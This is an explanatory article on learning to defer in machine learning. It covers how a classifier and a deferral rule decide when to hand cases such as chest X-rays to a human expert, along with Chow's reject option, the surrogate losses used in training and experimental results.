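# Learning to defer to human experts

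## What a deferral system is and what the best one would do

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns from past cases whether a model or an expert should decide each new one. The model is a classifier, a program that assigns each case one of a fixed set of labels. A second learned function, the deferral rule, either accepts the classifier's answer or hands the case to the expert, whose answer becomes final. Content moderation already worked roughly this way by 2020. According to Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, platforms such as Facebook let an algorithm filter the easy cases and left the rest to human moderators. The expert can also be another model. *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2022) treats a small model that defers to a larger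 one, which takes more computation to run, as the same mathematical problem.

A common example, used in *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023), is detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. A hospital has a classifier and a radiologist, and either can read the films. In a deferral system, only one of them gives the answer for each film. The hospital could instead show the radiologist the classifier's answer as a second opinion, but Mozannar and colleagues point out that people rely too heavily on such advice when it is wrong, and that teams of a person and a model rarely do better than the person or the model alone.

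The features $x$ are the classifier's entire input, here the pixels of the film. The label $y$ is the correct answer, pneumonia or no pneumonia. The classifier's answer is $h(x)$ and the radiologist's is $m$. The deferral rule $r(x)$ equals 0 when the classifier decides and 1 when the radiologist does. It uses only $x$ and chooses before the radiologist has looked at the film. The radiologist may know much that is not in $x$, such as the patient's history. Coverage is the share of cases that the classifier decides, so a coverage of 1 means full automation and 0 means that the radiologist reads every film.

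To learn $h$ and $r$, the hospital needs past cases as triples $(x, y, m)$, where $x$ is the film, $y$ is the true label and $m$ is the expert's answer. Both $y$ and $m$ can come from doctors and still differ. In the example of Mozannar and colleagues, $y$ could be the consensus of three or more radiologists, while $m$ is the reading of a single radiologist outside that group. Such data are expensive because every film needs both $y$ and $m$. They also leave out whatever else the radiologist knew at the time. An algorithm can learn from them how often the radiologist is right on a certain kind of film, but not why.

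### The system loss

The quantity to make small is the error of classifier and expert together. Mozannar and Sontag write it as an average over cases in which only the answer of whoever decides counts. With a fee $\beta$ for each consultation, it reads

$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x)=0\}+\big(\mathbf{1}\{m\neq y\}+\beta\big)\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x)=1\}\Big].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all cases the hospital might see. This version uses 0-1 errors, which count a missed pneumonia and a false alarm equally, but other loss functions can replace them.

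Suppose 1,000 films arrive. The classifier decides 700 of them and gets 35 wrong, and the radiologist decides the other 300 and gets 24 wrong. Coverage is 0.7. With a fee of 0.02 per consultation, the system loss is (35 + 24 + 300 × 0.02) / 1,000, or 0.065. The answers the classifier would have given on the radiologist's 300 films do not affect the loss. At this fee, fifty consultations add as much to the loss as one wrong diagnosis.

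### The optimal rule

Two probabilities determine who should label a given film. The class probability $\eta_k(x)$ is the true probability that the label is $k$, given the features $x$. The expert accuracy $\alpha(x)$ is the probability that the radiologist gives the correct label on films with features $x$, averaged over everything else the radiologist might know about those patients.

The system loss is an average over films. If $h$ and $r$ may be any functions whatever, the choice made for one film places no restriction on the choice for another, so the smallest average comes from picking the cheapest action on each film separately. Take one film $x$. Announcing label $k$ is wrong with probability $1-\eta_k(x)$, so the best label to announce is the likeliest one, at an expected loss of $1-\max_k \eta_k(x)$. Deferring has an expected loss of $1-\alpha(x)+\beta$. Deferring is therefore the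 better action when $1-\alpha(x)+\beta < 1-\max_k\eta_k(x)$, which rearranges to

$$\alpha(x)-\beta>\max_k \eta_k(x).$$

When the two sides are equal, both actions are equally good. Mozannar and Sontag prove the rule for the case with no fee, and Narasimhan and colleagues state it with a fee. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the version for several experts, which replaces the single expert with whichever expert is most accurate on the case.

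Here is the rule on three imaginary films, with a fee of 0.02:

| Film | $\max_k\eta_k(x)$ | $\alpha(x)$ | Expected loss, classifier decides | Expected loss, radiologist decides | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lungs | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.07 | Classifier |
| Faint shadow that the patient's history usually explains | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.14 | Radiologist |
| Faint shadow that this radiologist often misreads | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.47 | Classifier |

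In the last row, the classifier should decide, even though it is barely better than a coin toss and most people would want a doctor to look. This doctor does worse on such films, so deferring would add five wrong diagnoses per hundred patients, plus the fees.

A bad deferral decision adds the gap between the two expected losses in the table, which is 0.26 on the film with the telling history and only 0.04 on the clear one. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), a study of small models backed by larger ones, proves more generally that a deferral rule's excess loss over the optimal rule depends on the cases where the two rules disagree, each weighted by the gap between the two deciders' expected losses. Rough estimates of $\eta$ and $\alpha$ are therefore harmless on films where one decider is clearly better, and they add little loss on films where the two are nearly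 tied.

Where can $\alpha(x)$ exceed the largest class probability in the first place? Imagine a radiologist who has nothing but the film. Given $x$, the radiologist's answer then carries no further information about the label, and

$$\alpha(x)=\sum_k \eta_k(x)\,\Pr(m=k\mid x)\;\le\;\max_k\eta_k(x),$$

since an average cannot exceed its largest term. A perfect classifier would never gain by deferring to such a person. In the ideal case, then, the whole value of the expert lies in information that $x$ does not contain. Real classifiers are far from perfect, having learned from limited data, and that gives a second and very practical reason to defer. If a finished classifier is already in place, its own chance of being right on the film, $\eta_{h(x)}(x)$, replaces the maximum in the rule.

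Mozannar and Sontag simulated a radiologist with side information in an experiment on a large public collection of chest X-rays. The radiologist was more likely to be right when the film contained support devices. They reasoned that a patient with such devices may have a medical history that the doctor knows. In one setting, the radiologist was right with probability 1 on films with devices and 0.7 on the others. If there is no fee for deferring, the optimal rule for that radiologist is to hand over every film with a device, and the others only when the most likely label has a probability below 0.7.

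### Chow's reject option

The idea that a classifier may decline to answer is much older than learning to defer. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, then described an optimal rejection rule and worked out how the error rate and the rejection rate depend on each other. In this older setting nobody models what happens after a rejection. Declining to answer simply costs a constant $c$. Since answering costs $1-\max_k\eta_k(x)$ in expectation, the optimal policy is to reject when

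$$\max_k\eta_k(x)<1-c.$$

This is Chow's rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) assumes $c$ is between 0 and 0.5, so the classifier always rejects when it has less than a 50% chance of being right. With two labels, the classifier would never reject if $c$ were larger, because the more likely label always has a probability of at least one half.

A reject option is useful even on its own. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) list two benefits, which are higher accuracy on the cases the model keeps and human time spent on only a few cases. They also note that a model can reach almost any accuracy by answering only where it is most confident, but its coverage is then low. Setting $c$, the cost of rejection, is also hard when the harm from a wrong answer and the burden of a rejection are measured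 in different units, such as a patient's health and a doctor's hours. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, show that the designer can instead fix a maximum error rate on the accepted cases or a minimum coverage. In all three settings, the best strategy is to reject cases whose probability of error is above a threshold.

That threshold is also the weakness of Chow's rule when a real person receives the rejected cases. The two films in the table with a faint shadow both have a largest class probability of 0.60, so Chow's rule treats them alike whatever the value of $c$ and sends one of them to the wrong decider. With $c$ at 0.2, it rejects both. It also keeps a film on which the classifier is right with probability 0.93, even if the radiologist would be right with probability 0.99 and the gain in accuracy would exceed the fee of 0.02.

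The two rules coincide when the expert's accuracy $\alpha(x)$ has the same value $a$ on every film, because the cost of deferring is then always $1-a+\beta$, and that constant can serve as $c$. For example, a radiologist who is right on 90 per cent of films of every kind, with a fee of 0.02, corresponds to a rejection cost of 0.12. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) reaches Chow's problem another way, by removing the expert's errors from the deferral objective and keeping only the fee.

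Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) extended rejection to deferral in *Predict Responsibly* and proposed the name "learning to defer". They took the usual loss for learning with rejection, replaced its constant penalty with the human decision-maker's loss on each case, and proved that rejection is the special case in which that loss is constant. Their example is a model for melanoma, a skin cancer, that does badly on tumours without pigment. A model with an ordinary reject option would pass all of these to the doctor. Madras and colleagues argue that the model should keep them if the doctor is even worse at them. Likewise, if a decision-maker treats one group unfairly, a less biased model should defer less often on that group's cases. They simulated the decision-makers in their experiments because data on real decisions were hard to obtain, so their results support the logic of the method more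 than its value in a clinic.

### Why training needs a surrogate loss

The optimal rule depends on $\eta$ and $\alpha$, which nobody knows. The hospital has only its triples. The standard way to fit a model to data is gradient descent, which repeatedly computes how the loss changes when each parameter changes very slightly, then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

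Gradient descent does not work on the system loss. Suppose a film shows a patient with pneumonia, and the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.45. A small change in the parameters that raises the probability to 0.46 is an improvement, but the classifier still answers "no pneumonia" and the loss on this film is still 1. The loss stays at 1 until the probability passes 0.5, where it drops to 0. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist, so gradient descent has no direction to follow. The deferral rule also switches between 0 and 1, so it has the same problem. The difficulty is not limited to gradient descent. Mozannar and colleagues proved that, even when some linear classifier and linear deferral rule together make no errors, no efficient algorithm can be sure of finding a linear pair with an error rate appreciably below one half, unless NP and RP,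 two classes of computational problems that most computer scientists believe to be different, are the same.

Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth function that they minimize in place of the system loss. In ordinary classification, the usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label. For the film above, cross-entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.78 when the probability rises from 0.45 to 0.46, and gradient descent can follow that slope.

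The danger is that the smooth loss may have its minimum in the wrong place. The basic safeguard is Bayes-consistency. In the definition that Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) give in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, a surrogate loss $L_{\text{sur}}$ is Bayes-consistent if, for every sequence of models $f_1, f_2, \dots$ (each $f_n$ fixing both a classifier and a deferral rule),

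$$L_{\text{sur}}(f_n)-\inf_f L_{\text{sur}}(f)\to 0\quad\text{implies}\quad L(f_n)-\inf_f L(f)\to 0,$$

where inf stands for the lowest value that any function can reach or approach. Driving the surrogate to its minimum then drives the system loss to its minimum as well, and the resulting system makes the same decisions as the optimal rule, ties aside.

Sensible-looking losses can fail this test. Mozannar and Sontag examined a version of the Madras loss for any number of labels. It adds the classifier's cross-entropy and the expert's plain error, each multiplied by the weight the deferral rule gives that decider. For films with the faint shadow that the radiologist often misreads, leaving the fee aside, the lowest cross-entropy any classifier can reach is $-0.6\ln 0.6-0.4\ln 0.4$, about 0.67. The radiologist's expected error is 0.45. The loss is therefore smallest when all the weight is on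 the radiologist, even though the classifier would be wrong less often, with probability 0.40. Because the loss compares cross-entropy with plain error, it sends the film to the wrong decider however much data the hospital collects. Mozannar and Sontag proved that this loss is not Bayes-consistent in general, and proposed the first consistent loss for more than two labels. Even a consistent loss's guarantee holds only for a search over all possible functions, which no actual model allows.

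## Why the classifier and the deferral rule are trained together

The optimal rule compares two probabilities, so the obvious way to build a deferral system is to estimate each with its own model and compare the estimates. This is the compare-confidence method, and it has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the films and their labels, $(x,y)$, as if there were no expert. Its outputs estimate the class probabilities $\eta(x)$.
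2. Train a second model on the same films to predict whether the expert's answer was right, that is, whether $m=y$. Its output estimates $\alpha(x)$.
3. On a new film, defer if the second model's output minus the fee $\beta$ is larger than the classifier's highest probability.

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues introduced the method in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) and applied it to diabetic retinopathy, a disease in which high blood sugar damages the retina. Their classifier decided from a photograph of the back of the eye whether the patient needed a specialist. For step 3, they trained two small extra networks, one to predict the doctors' errors and one to predict the classifier's, instead of using the classifier's own probabilities. They then ranked the photographs by the difference between the two predictions and automated those where the classifier had the greatest predicted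 advantage. Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5%, and the classifier alone about 4%. Dividing the photographs optimally between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. Part of that gain came from using the doctors' freed time for extra opinions on the remaining photographs, which a plain deferral system doesn't do.

With unlimited data and capacity, the compare-confidence method reaches the optimal rule. Take all films with the same features $x$, and let $q$ be the probability that the second model gives to "the expert is right". Its expected cross-entropy on these films is

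$$-\alpha(x)\ln q-(1-\alpha(x))\ln(1-q),$$

which is smallest at $q=\alpha(x)$. By the same argument, the classifier's outputs settle at $\eta(x)$, and step 3 becomes the optimal rule. Ignoring the expert in step 1 does no harm here, since the optimal classifier simply announces the likeliest label.

The method can work even without unlimited capacity. In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) prove that it is enough for the available classifiers to include the one that always predicts the most likely label. Some available deferral rule then forms the best possible pair with that classifier, however simple the deferral rules are.

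### What a limited classifier should learn

The available model class often does not contain that classifier. A small model may be unable to do well on every kind of film, so training determines which kinds it makes its mistakes on.

Suppose that 60% of films show support devices, and that the radiologist is always right on those and guesses on the rest. Deferring to the radiologist carries no fee. The hospital can choose only between two simple classifiers. The general one is right on 70% of each kind of film. The specialised one is right on 95% of films without devices and 50% of films with them.

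| Classifier | Films with devices | Films without devices | Classifier alone | With the radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 70% | 70% | 70% | 88% |
| Specialised | 50% | 95% | 68% | 98% |

Separate training picks the general classifier because its accuracy is 70%, compared with 68% for the specialised one. The deferral rule then sends the films with devices to the radiologist. Out of 100 films, the radiologist gets all 60 of those right and the classifier gets 28 of the other 40 right, for a total of 88. Joint training minimizes the system loss, which ignores the classifier's answers on films sent to the radiologist, so it picks the specialised classifier and the total rises to 60 + 38 = 98. A better deferral rule could not bring the general classifier's total up to 98. Even if the rule also deferred exactly the 12 films that the classifier gets wrong among the remaining 40, the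 radiologist would be guessing on them and would get about six right.

*Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) gives a condition, for models trained by gradient descent, under which the classifier with the lowest average loss on all cases does not make the best system. The condition is that the gradient of the classifier's loss is not zero when averaged over the cases that the best deferral rule for it would hand over. At the minimum, the gradient over all cases is zero, so the handed-over cases and the kept cases contribute equal and opposite amounts to it. Once the expert takes the handed-over cases, only the contribution from the kept cases matters, and a small step against that gradient lowers the classifier's loss on them. A classifier trained on all cases avoids this problem only if both contributions are zero, which would be something of a coincidence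 in a model of limited capacity.

Okati and colleagues turn the argument into a training method. They train a classifier on all the training cases, find the ones on which the human does better, retrain the classifier on the rest, and repeat. Under mild conditions, each round lowers the loss. A separate model then learns to imitate the final division of cases, because nobody knows whether the human or the classifier will be right on a new case. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, had trained systems end to end so that the model would concentrate on cases that people find hard. In scientific discovery and medical diagnosis, teams of people and models did better than either alone.

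### The two-group experiment

Mozannar and Sontag tested the capacity argument on simulated data. In each of 200 trials, they generated two groups of cases with ten features and two possible labels. Within each group, the cases with each label followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a random centre and spread. The relative size of the groups was also random. The simulated expert followed the optimal rule for one of the groups. The classifier and the deferral rule both had to be linear. Each trial had 1,000 cases for training and 1,000 for testing.

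The jointly trained system's accuracy was on average 6.39 percentage points higher than the compare-confidence method's (95% confidence interval 3.71 to 9.06). It also did as well as a benchmark that trained its classifier only on the group the expert had not mastered, using the group labels, which the joint system never saw (difference 0.22 points, interval −1.71 to 2.15).

Mozannar and Sontag's 6.39-point gain depends on how they set one parameter of their loss. The loss treats deferral as one more class, and a reweighting parameter $w$ sets how much the true label counts on cases that the expert gets right. They tried $w$ at 0, 0.5 and 1 and reported the best result, which came from $w=0$. At that setting, the classifier learns labels only from cases that the expert gets wrong. With the other two values, the joint system only matched the compare-confidence method. They argue that a linear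 model is too simple to fit the labels everywhere and also adapt to the expert. The gain therefore came from specialisation and did not appear at $w=1$, the only Bayes-consistent setting of the three.

Training the classifier and the deferral rule together does not guarantee finding the best pair. Mozannar and colleagues later constructed a linear problem in which some pair makes no errors, but both the compare-confidence method and training with the earlier joint losses failed to find such a pair.

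### How large the gap can be

Charusaie and colleagues put bounds on what separate training can lose. Their measure of capacity is the VC dimension, written $d$, which is the largest number of cases that a class of two-label models can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the class of classifiers and $\mathcal{R}$ the class of deferral rules. For two labels, no fee and unlimited data, the bound is

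$$\frac{1}{d(\mathcal{H})+1}\;\le\;\Delta\;\le\;\frac{d(\mathcal{R})}{d(\mathcal{H})}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the extra system loss from separate training under the worst combination of data and expert, after the designer has picked the best model classes with the given VC dimensions.

The lower bound comes from an example with four kinds of case at the corners of a square, where diagonally opposite corners share a label. A straight line can classify any three corners correctly, but never all four. Suppose the corners are almost equally common, and the expert is wrong only on the rarest one. A classifier trained alone misses the rarest corner, because that adds the fewest errors. The expert is wrong there too, so the system fails on about a quarter of cases whatever the deferral rule does. Joint training finds a line that misses the most common corner instead, defers that corner to the expert,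 and makes no errors. The gap is about 1/4, which matches the formula for $d(\mathcal{H})=3$. For linear classifiers on ten features, like those in the Gaussian experiment, the worst-case gap is at least 1/12, or about 8 percentage points.

Both bounds shrink as the classifier gets more complex. For a large neural network, the lower bound is close to zero. The proof establishes the upper bound only for one specially chosen pair of model classes, so a hospital's network may do worse. The upper bound is also uninformative when the deferral rule is as complex as the classifier, because the ratio is then 1 and no loss of this kind can exceed 1.

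An experiment by Charusaie and colleagues was consistent with the theorem. They trained small networks on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, with a simulated expert who is always right on five classes and guesses on the other five. As they enlarged the classifier and kept the deferral rule's size fixed, the advantage of joint training shrank. The hospital may therefore be able to train a very large classifier without the expert's answers, though it may still need the expert's help when using the classifier.

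### When data are scarce

Limited data can have a similar effect to limited capacity. Mozannar and Sontag used CIFAR-10 with the same kind of simulated expert and varied the number of training images. With 2,000 images, the joint system was right on 70.12% of test images and the compare-confidence method on 62.33%. With all 50,000, the joint system led by only about 0.9 percentage points.

They attribute the large gap at 2,000 images mainly to the number of networks. The compare-confidence method trains two, and each must learn from the same few images which edges, colours and shapes matter. The joint system is a single network with eleven outputs, ten for the labels and one for deferring. These outputs share all the earlier layers, so those layers learn from both the labels and the expert's record.

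The coverage figures suggest that how often each method deferred also mattered. With 2,000 training images, the joint system classified about 36% of the test images itself, while the compare-confidence method classified about 73%. The joint system was right on 72% of the images it kept, compared with 59% for the compare-confidence method. The compare-confidence method may have deferred so rarely because a network that has memorised a small training set is often overconfident on new images. The experiment also put no penalty on deferring. A penalty of about 0.21 per deferral would have cancelled the joint system's whole advantage, unless retraining with the penalty had changed its behaviour.

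More recently, Montreuil and colleagues separated the benefit of sharing a network from the benefit of specialisation. They compared three ways of training on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, with 8, 16 or 32 experts available. Joint training with shared layers beat joint training with separate networks by about 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 percentage points, respectively. Joint training with separate networks and training in two stages differed by less than 0.1 points, in no consistent direction. On this easy task, then, almost all of the small benefit of joint training came from sharing layers rather than from letting the classifier adapt to the experts.

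Mozannar and Sontag's other results are similarly mixed. On CIFAR-100, which is much harder, joint training led by 1.6 points on average when the simulated expert knew between 30 and 90 of the 100 classes. On about 25,000 tweets labelled for hate speech and offensive language, the two methods were within half a point of each other for all three simulated experts, and compare-confidence was slightly ahead for one.

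All of these images and tweets came with both a true label and an expert's answer. In practice, the expert's answers are usually scarcer. A hospital may have 50,000 labelled films but only 1,000 that a given radiologist has read. Separate training can use all the labelled films for the classifier and needs the 1,000 only for the deferral rule, whereas plain joint training has to learn both from the 1,000. Charusaie and colleagues show that this can make separate training the better choice. If the class of classifiers contains the one that always predicts the most likely label, their error bound for separate training has a term for the classifier's complexity that shrinks as the number of labelled cases grows. In the bound for joint training, the same term shrinks only as the expert answers more cases.

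On CIFAR-10, separate training did better than joint training when most images had no expert answer. Training the network first on the labelled images and then jointly on those with expert answers improved on joint training alone, but still did worse than separate training when expert answers were few.

The hospital can also choose which films the radiologist reads. Charusaie and colleagues propose an algorithm that keeps a set of candidate models of where the expert errs, and asks for the expert's answer only where they disagree. Once the candidates agree closely enough, the algorithm uses their predictions in place of expert answers and trains the classifier and deferral rule together on a large labelled set. The number of expert answers needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of zero system loss grows roughly with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ when cases are selected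 at random. The guarantee requires that some available pair of classifier and deferral rule makes no errors, and that the features $x$ fully determine when the expert is wrong. The second condition is hard for a real radiologist to meet, since they may read the same film differently on two days.

### When the expert is unavailable

The specialised classifier in the example above is no better than a coin toss on 60% of the films, which is harmless as long as the radiologist reads them. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, object that real organisations cannot count on this. In their example, payment fraud, a model decides most purchases and human analysts review perhaps 5%. If training stops correcting the classifier on cases likely to be deferred, its scores on those cases are worthless. Analysts who normally use the score as one piece of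 evidence then lose it for the purchases they review. If the analysts become temporarily unavailable, the classifier has to decide cases it was not properly trained on. Leitão and colleagues infer these problems from how the method works and do not measure the harm.

How poorly the classifier performs without the expert depends on the loss function. With $w=1$, the loss of Mozannar and Sontag still trains the classifier on the true label of every case. With $w=0$, it doesn't train the classifier on the labels of cases that the expert answered correctly, so this setting, which won by 6.39 points, is also the most vulnerable to the expert's absence.

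Suppose the radiologist in the example is available for a share $p$ of the films, chosen at random, and the classifier must decide the rest alone. By a rough calculation, the system with the specialised classifier is then right on a share $0.98p+0.68(1-p)$ of films, and the system with the general one on $0.88p+0.70(1-p)$. The specialised classifier therefore gives better overall accuracy whenever $p$ is above 1/6, even if the radiologist is usually unavailable. However, patients with support devices would face more errors when the radiologist is unavailable.

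If the general classifier is right on 90% of both kinds of film instead of 70%, joint training still selects the specialised one, because system accuracy is 98% with it and 96% with the general one when the radiologist is always available. Without the radiologist, the specialised classifier is right on 68% of films and the general one on 90%. Specialising therefore gains 2 points when the radiologist is available and loses 22 otherwise, so it improves average accuracy only if the radiologist is available more than about 92% of the time. The system loss does not include this risk, since it assumes that an expert answers every deferred case.

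Leitão and colleagues suggest going back to training an ordinary classifier first and then fitting a deferral rule to it. A hospital could also keep both a jointly trained classifier and a general one. The general one needs no expert answers to train, and it could take over on days when no radiologist is available.

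## Treating deferral as an extra class: the softmax surrogate loss

Joint training needs a smooth loss whose minimum agrees with the optimal rule. Mozannar and Sontag found one by adding "defer" to the list of labels. With $K$ labels, one model then chooses among $K+1$ actions, just as an ordinary classifier chooses among labels. For the chest X-rays, the three actions are announcing pneumonia, announcing no pneumonia, and handing the film to the radiologist.

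The model computes a score for each action, $g_1(x),\dots,g_K(x)$ for the labels and $g_\perp(x)$ for deferring. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i(x)=\frac{\exp g_i(x)}{\sum_j \exp g_j(x)},$$

where the sum runs over all $K+1$ actions. The system takes the action with the highest score, so the same scores fix both the classifier and the deferral rule. On a past case $(x,y,m)$, the loss is

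$$-\ln p_y(x)-\mathbf{1}\{m=y\}\,\ln p_\perp(x).$$

This is the softmax surrogate loss. Its first term is the usual cross-entropy on the true label. The second is a cross-entropy on "defer" and applies only if the expert was right. The loss doesn't depend on which wrong answer the expert gave, so the hospital only has to record whether the radiologist's reading matched the label.

For a film that shows pneumonia, the model might currently give 0.5 to "pneumonia", 0.2 to "no pneumonia" and 0.3 to "defer". If the radiologist misread the film, the loss is $-\ln 0.5$, or 0.69, and a gradient step raises the score for "pneumonia" and lowers the other two. If the radiologist read it correctly, deferring is also correct, so the loss is $-\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.3$, or 1.90. This loss is smallest when "pneumonia" and "defer" each have a probability of 0.5, so the step raises the score for "defer", lowers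 the score for "no pneumonia" and leaves the score for "pneumonia" unchanged. Over many films, the deferral score rises on the kinds of film that the radiologist usually reads correctly.

On CIFAR-10, Mozannar and Sontag also tried computing the deferral score with a separate network instead of an extra output, and the results were identical.

### Giving each action its own cost

The loss comes from cost-sensitive learning, a form of classification in which every possible answer to a case has its own cost and the aim is the lowest expected cost. Let $c(i)$ be the cost of announcing label $i$ and $c(\perp)$ the cost of the expert's answer. Mozannar and Sontag proposed the following loss for any such problem:

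$$-\sum_{i}\Big(\max_j c(j)-c(i)\Big)\ln p_i(x).$$

The weight on each action is the highest loss among all the actions minus that action's own loss. With 0-1 errors and no fee, the highest loss is always 1, because at least one label is wrong. This gives the weights in the softmax surrogate: 1 for the true label, 0 for every wrong label, and, for deferring, 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise.

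The same formula can handle cases where some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose a missed pneumonia has a cost of 5 and a false alarm a cost of 1, whoever makes the mistake. On a film with a 30% chance of pneumonia, predicting "no pneumonia" has an expected cost of 1.5 and predicting "pneumonia" has an expected cost of 0.7. Deferring to a radiologist who is right 80% of the time, whatever the true label, has an expected cost of 0.44, so deferring is best. If no radiologist is free, the classifier should predict pneumonia even though it is the less likely label. A classifier that minimizes the loss assigns a probability of 0.44 to "defer", 0.38 to "pneumonia" and 0.18 to "no pneumonia". Mozannar and Sontag prove that the action with the lowest expected cost always gets the highest probability at the minimum. This is because the maximum in the formula is the same for every action, so the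 action with the lowest expected cost also has the largest expected saving.

### Why the minimum gives the optimal rule

The proof of Bayes-consistency for 0-1 errors needs only a little calculus. If the scores may be any functions of $x$, training can set them for each $x$ separately, so it is enough to look at all the films with one particular $x$. Among these, label $k$ occurs with probability $\eta_k$ and the expert is right with probability $\alpha$. The expected loss is

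$$-\sum_{k}\eta_k\ln p_k-\alpha\ln p_\perp .$$

Write $v_i$ for the weight on action $i$, so that $v_k=\eta_k$ for the labels and $v_\perp=\alpha$. The class probabilities add up to 1, so the weights add up to $1+\alpha$. Since $\ln p_i=g_i-\ln\sum_j\exp g_j$, the expected loss equals

$$-\sum_i v_i g_i+(1+\alpha)\ln\sum_j \exp g_j ,$$

and its derivative with respect to the score $g_i$ is $(1+\alpha)p_i-v_i$. Montreuil and colleagues give the same identity for any fixed weights. The expected loss is a convex, bowl-shaped function of the scores, so it is lowest where all these derivatives are zero:

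$$p_k=\frac{\eta_k}{1+\alpha},\qquad p_\perp=\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

(If a label has a probability of exactly zero, its score must go to minus infinity, and the loss only approaches its lowest value.) All the fractions have the same denominator, so the largest is $p_\perp$ when $\alpha>\max_k\eta_k$ and the fraction for the most likely label otherwise. This matches the optimal rule with no fee.

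Suppose $\eta=(0.6,\,0.4)$ and $\alpha=0.8$. Out of 100 such films, 60 show pneumonia, 40 do not, and the radiologist reads 80 correctly. The total loss then contains 60 terms for "pneumonia", 40 for "no pneumonia" and 80 for "defer", which makes 180. At the minimum, each action's probability is its share of the terms:

| Action | Terms | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Announce pneumonia | 60 | 0.333 |
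| Announce no pneumonia | 40 | 0.222 |
| Defer | 80 | 0.444 |

The system defers, which lowers its expected error on these films from 0.4 to 0.2. If the radiologist read only 55 of them correctly, the three probabilities would be 0.387, 0.258 and 0.355, and the classifier would decide. This is the case of the faint shadow that the radiologist often misreads, which the older loss based on the work of Madras and colleagues assigns to the wrong decision-maker. When the radiologist's accuracy is 0.8, the output for deferring is 0.444, so anyone who needs the accuracy can't use that output directly.

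Training never reaches the exact minimum of the surrogate loss, so it matters how much a small shortfall can raise the system loss. Charusaie and colleagues proved that if the surrogate is within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum, the system loss is within $\sqrt{16K\varepsilon}$ of its own minimum. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) derives a bound that equals $2\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ for a single expert, regardless of the number of labels $K$. With two labels and $\varepsilon=0.0002$, these bounds are 0.08 and 0.04. Because of the square root, making either bound ten times smaller requires bringing the surrogate loss a hundred times closer to its minimum. Both bounds assume a search over all possible functions, so they do not rule out failures like the one Mozannar and colleagues constructed for linear models.

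### Reweighting the cases that the expert gets right

When the expert is right, the two terms of the loss pull the scores towards different actions. The reweighting parameter $w$ that Mozannar and Sontag varied in the two-group experiment sets the strength of the pull towards the label:

$$-\big(w\,\mathbf{1}\{m=y\}+\mathbf{1}\{m\neq y\}\big)\ln p_y(x)-\mathbf{1}\{m=y\}\ln p_\perp(x).$$

At $w=1$, this is the original loss. At $w=0$, training on a film that the radiologist read correctly only raises the score for deferring, so a small model can use its capacity for the films that the radiologist misread.

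The loss is no longer Bayes-consistent when $w$ differs from 1, as the weights in the proof show. If the expert is equally accurate whatever the true label, the weight on label $k$ becomes $\eta_k\,[1-(1-w)\alpha]$, while the weight on deferring is still $\alpha$. With $w$ below 1, the label weights shrink and the system defers too often. For example, the classifier should keep a film when its label has a probability of 0.6 and the radiologist has an accuracy of 0.55, but at $w=0.5$ the label's weight is only 0.435, so the film goes to the radiologist. With $w$ above 1, the system defers too rarely. At $w=2$, the same label has a weight of 1.08, so the classifier keeps the film even when the radiologist has an accuracy of 0.8. Any $w$ other than 1 causes such mistakes on films where the label's probability is close enough to the radiologist's accuracy.

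If the expert's accuracy differs between labels, the classifier may even predict the less likely label. For example, if pneumonia has a probability of 0.52 and the radiologist correctly reads half of the films with pneumonia but only a tenth of those without, the weights at $w=0$ are 0.26 for "pneumonia", 0.43 for "no pneumonia" and 0.31 for "defer". The classifier therefore predicts "no pneumonia", although its probability is only 0.48.

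An inconsistent loss can still give better results. Mozannar and Sontag trained on all of CIFAR-10 with ten simulated experts, who knew between one and ten of the classes perfectly and guessed on the others. System accuracy averaged over the ten experts was 95.1% with $w=0.5$, 94.5% with $w=1$ and 94.1% for the compare-confidence method. The expert who knew three classes was right on 93% of the images deferred at $w=0.5$ but only 74% at $w=1$. Mozannar and Sontag point out that this kind of expert suits a low $w$. Deferring every image from a class that the expert knows perfectly cannot add an error. The advantage of a low $w$ may well be smaller with a radiologist who is right on 85 or 90% of every kind of film.

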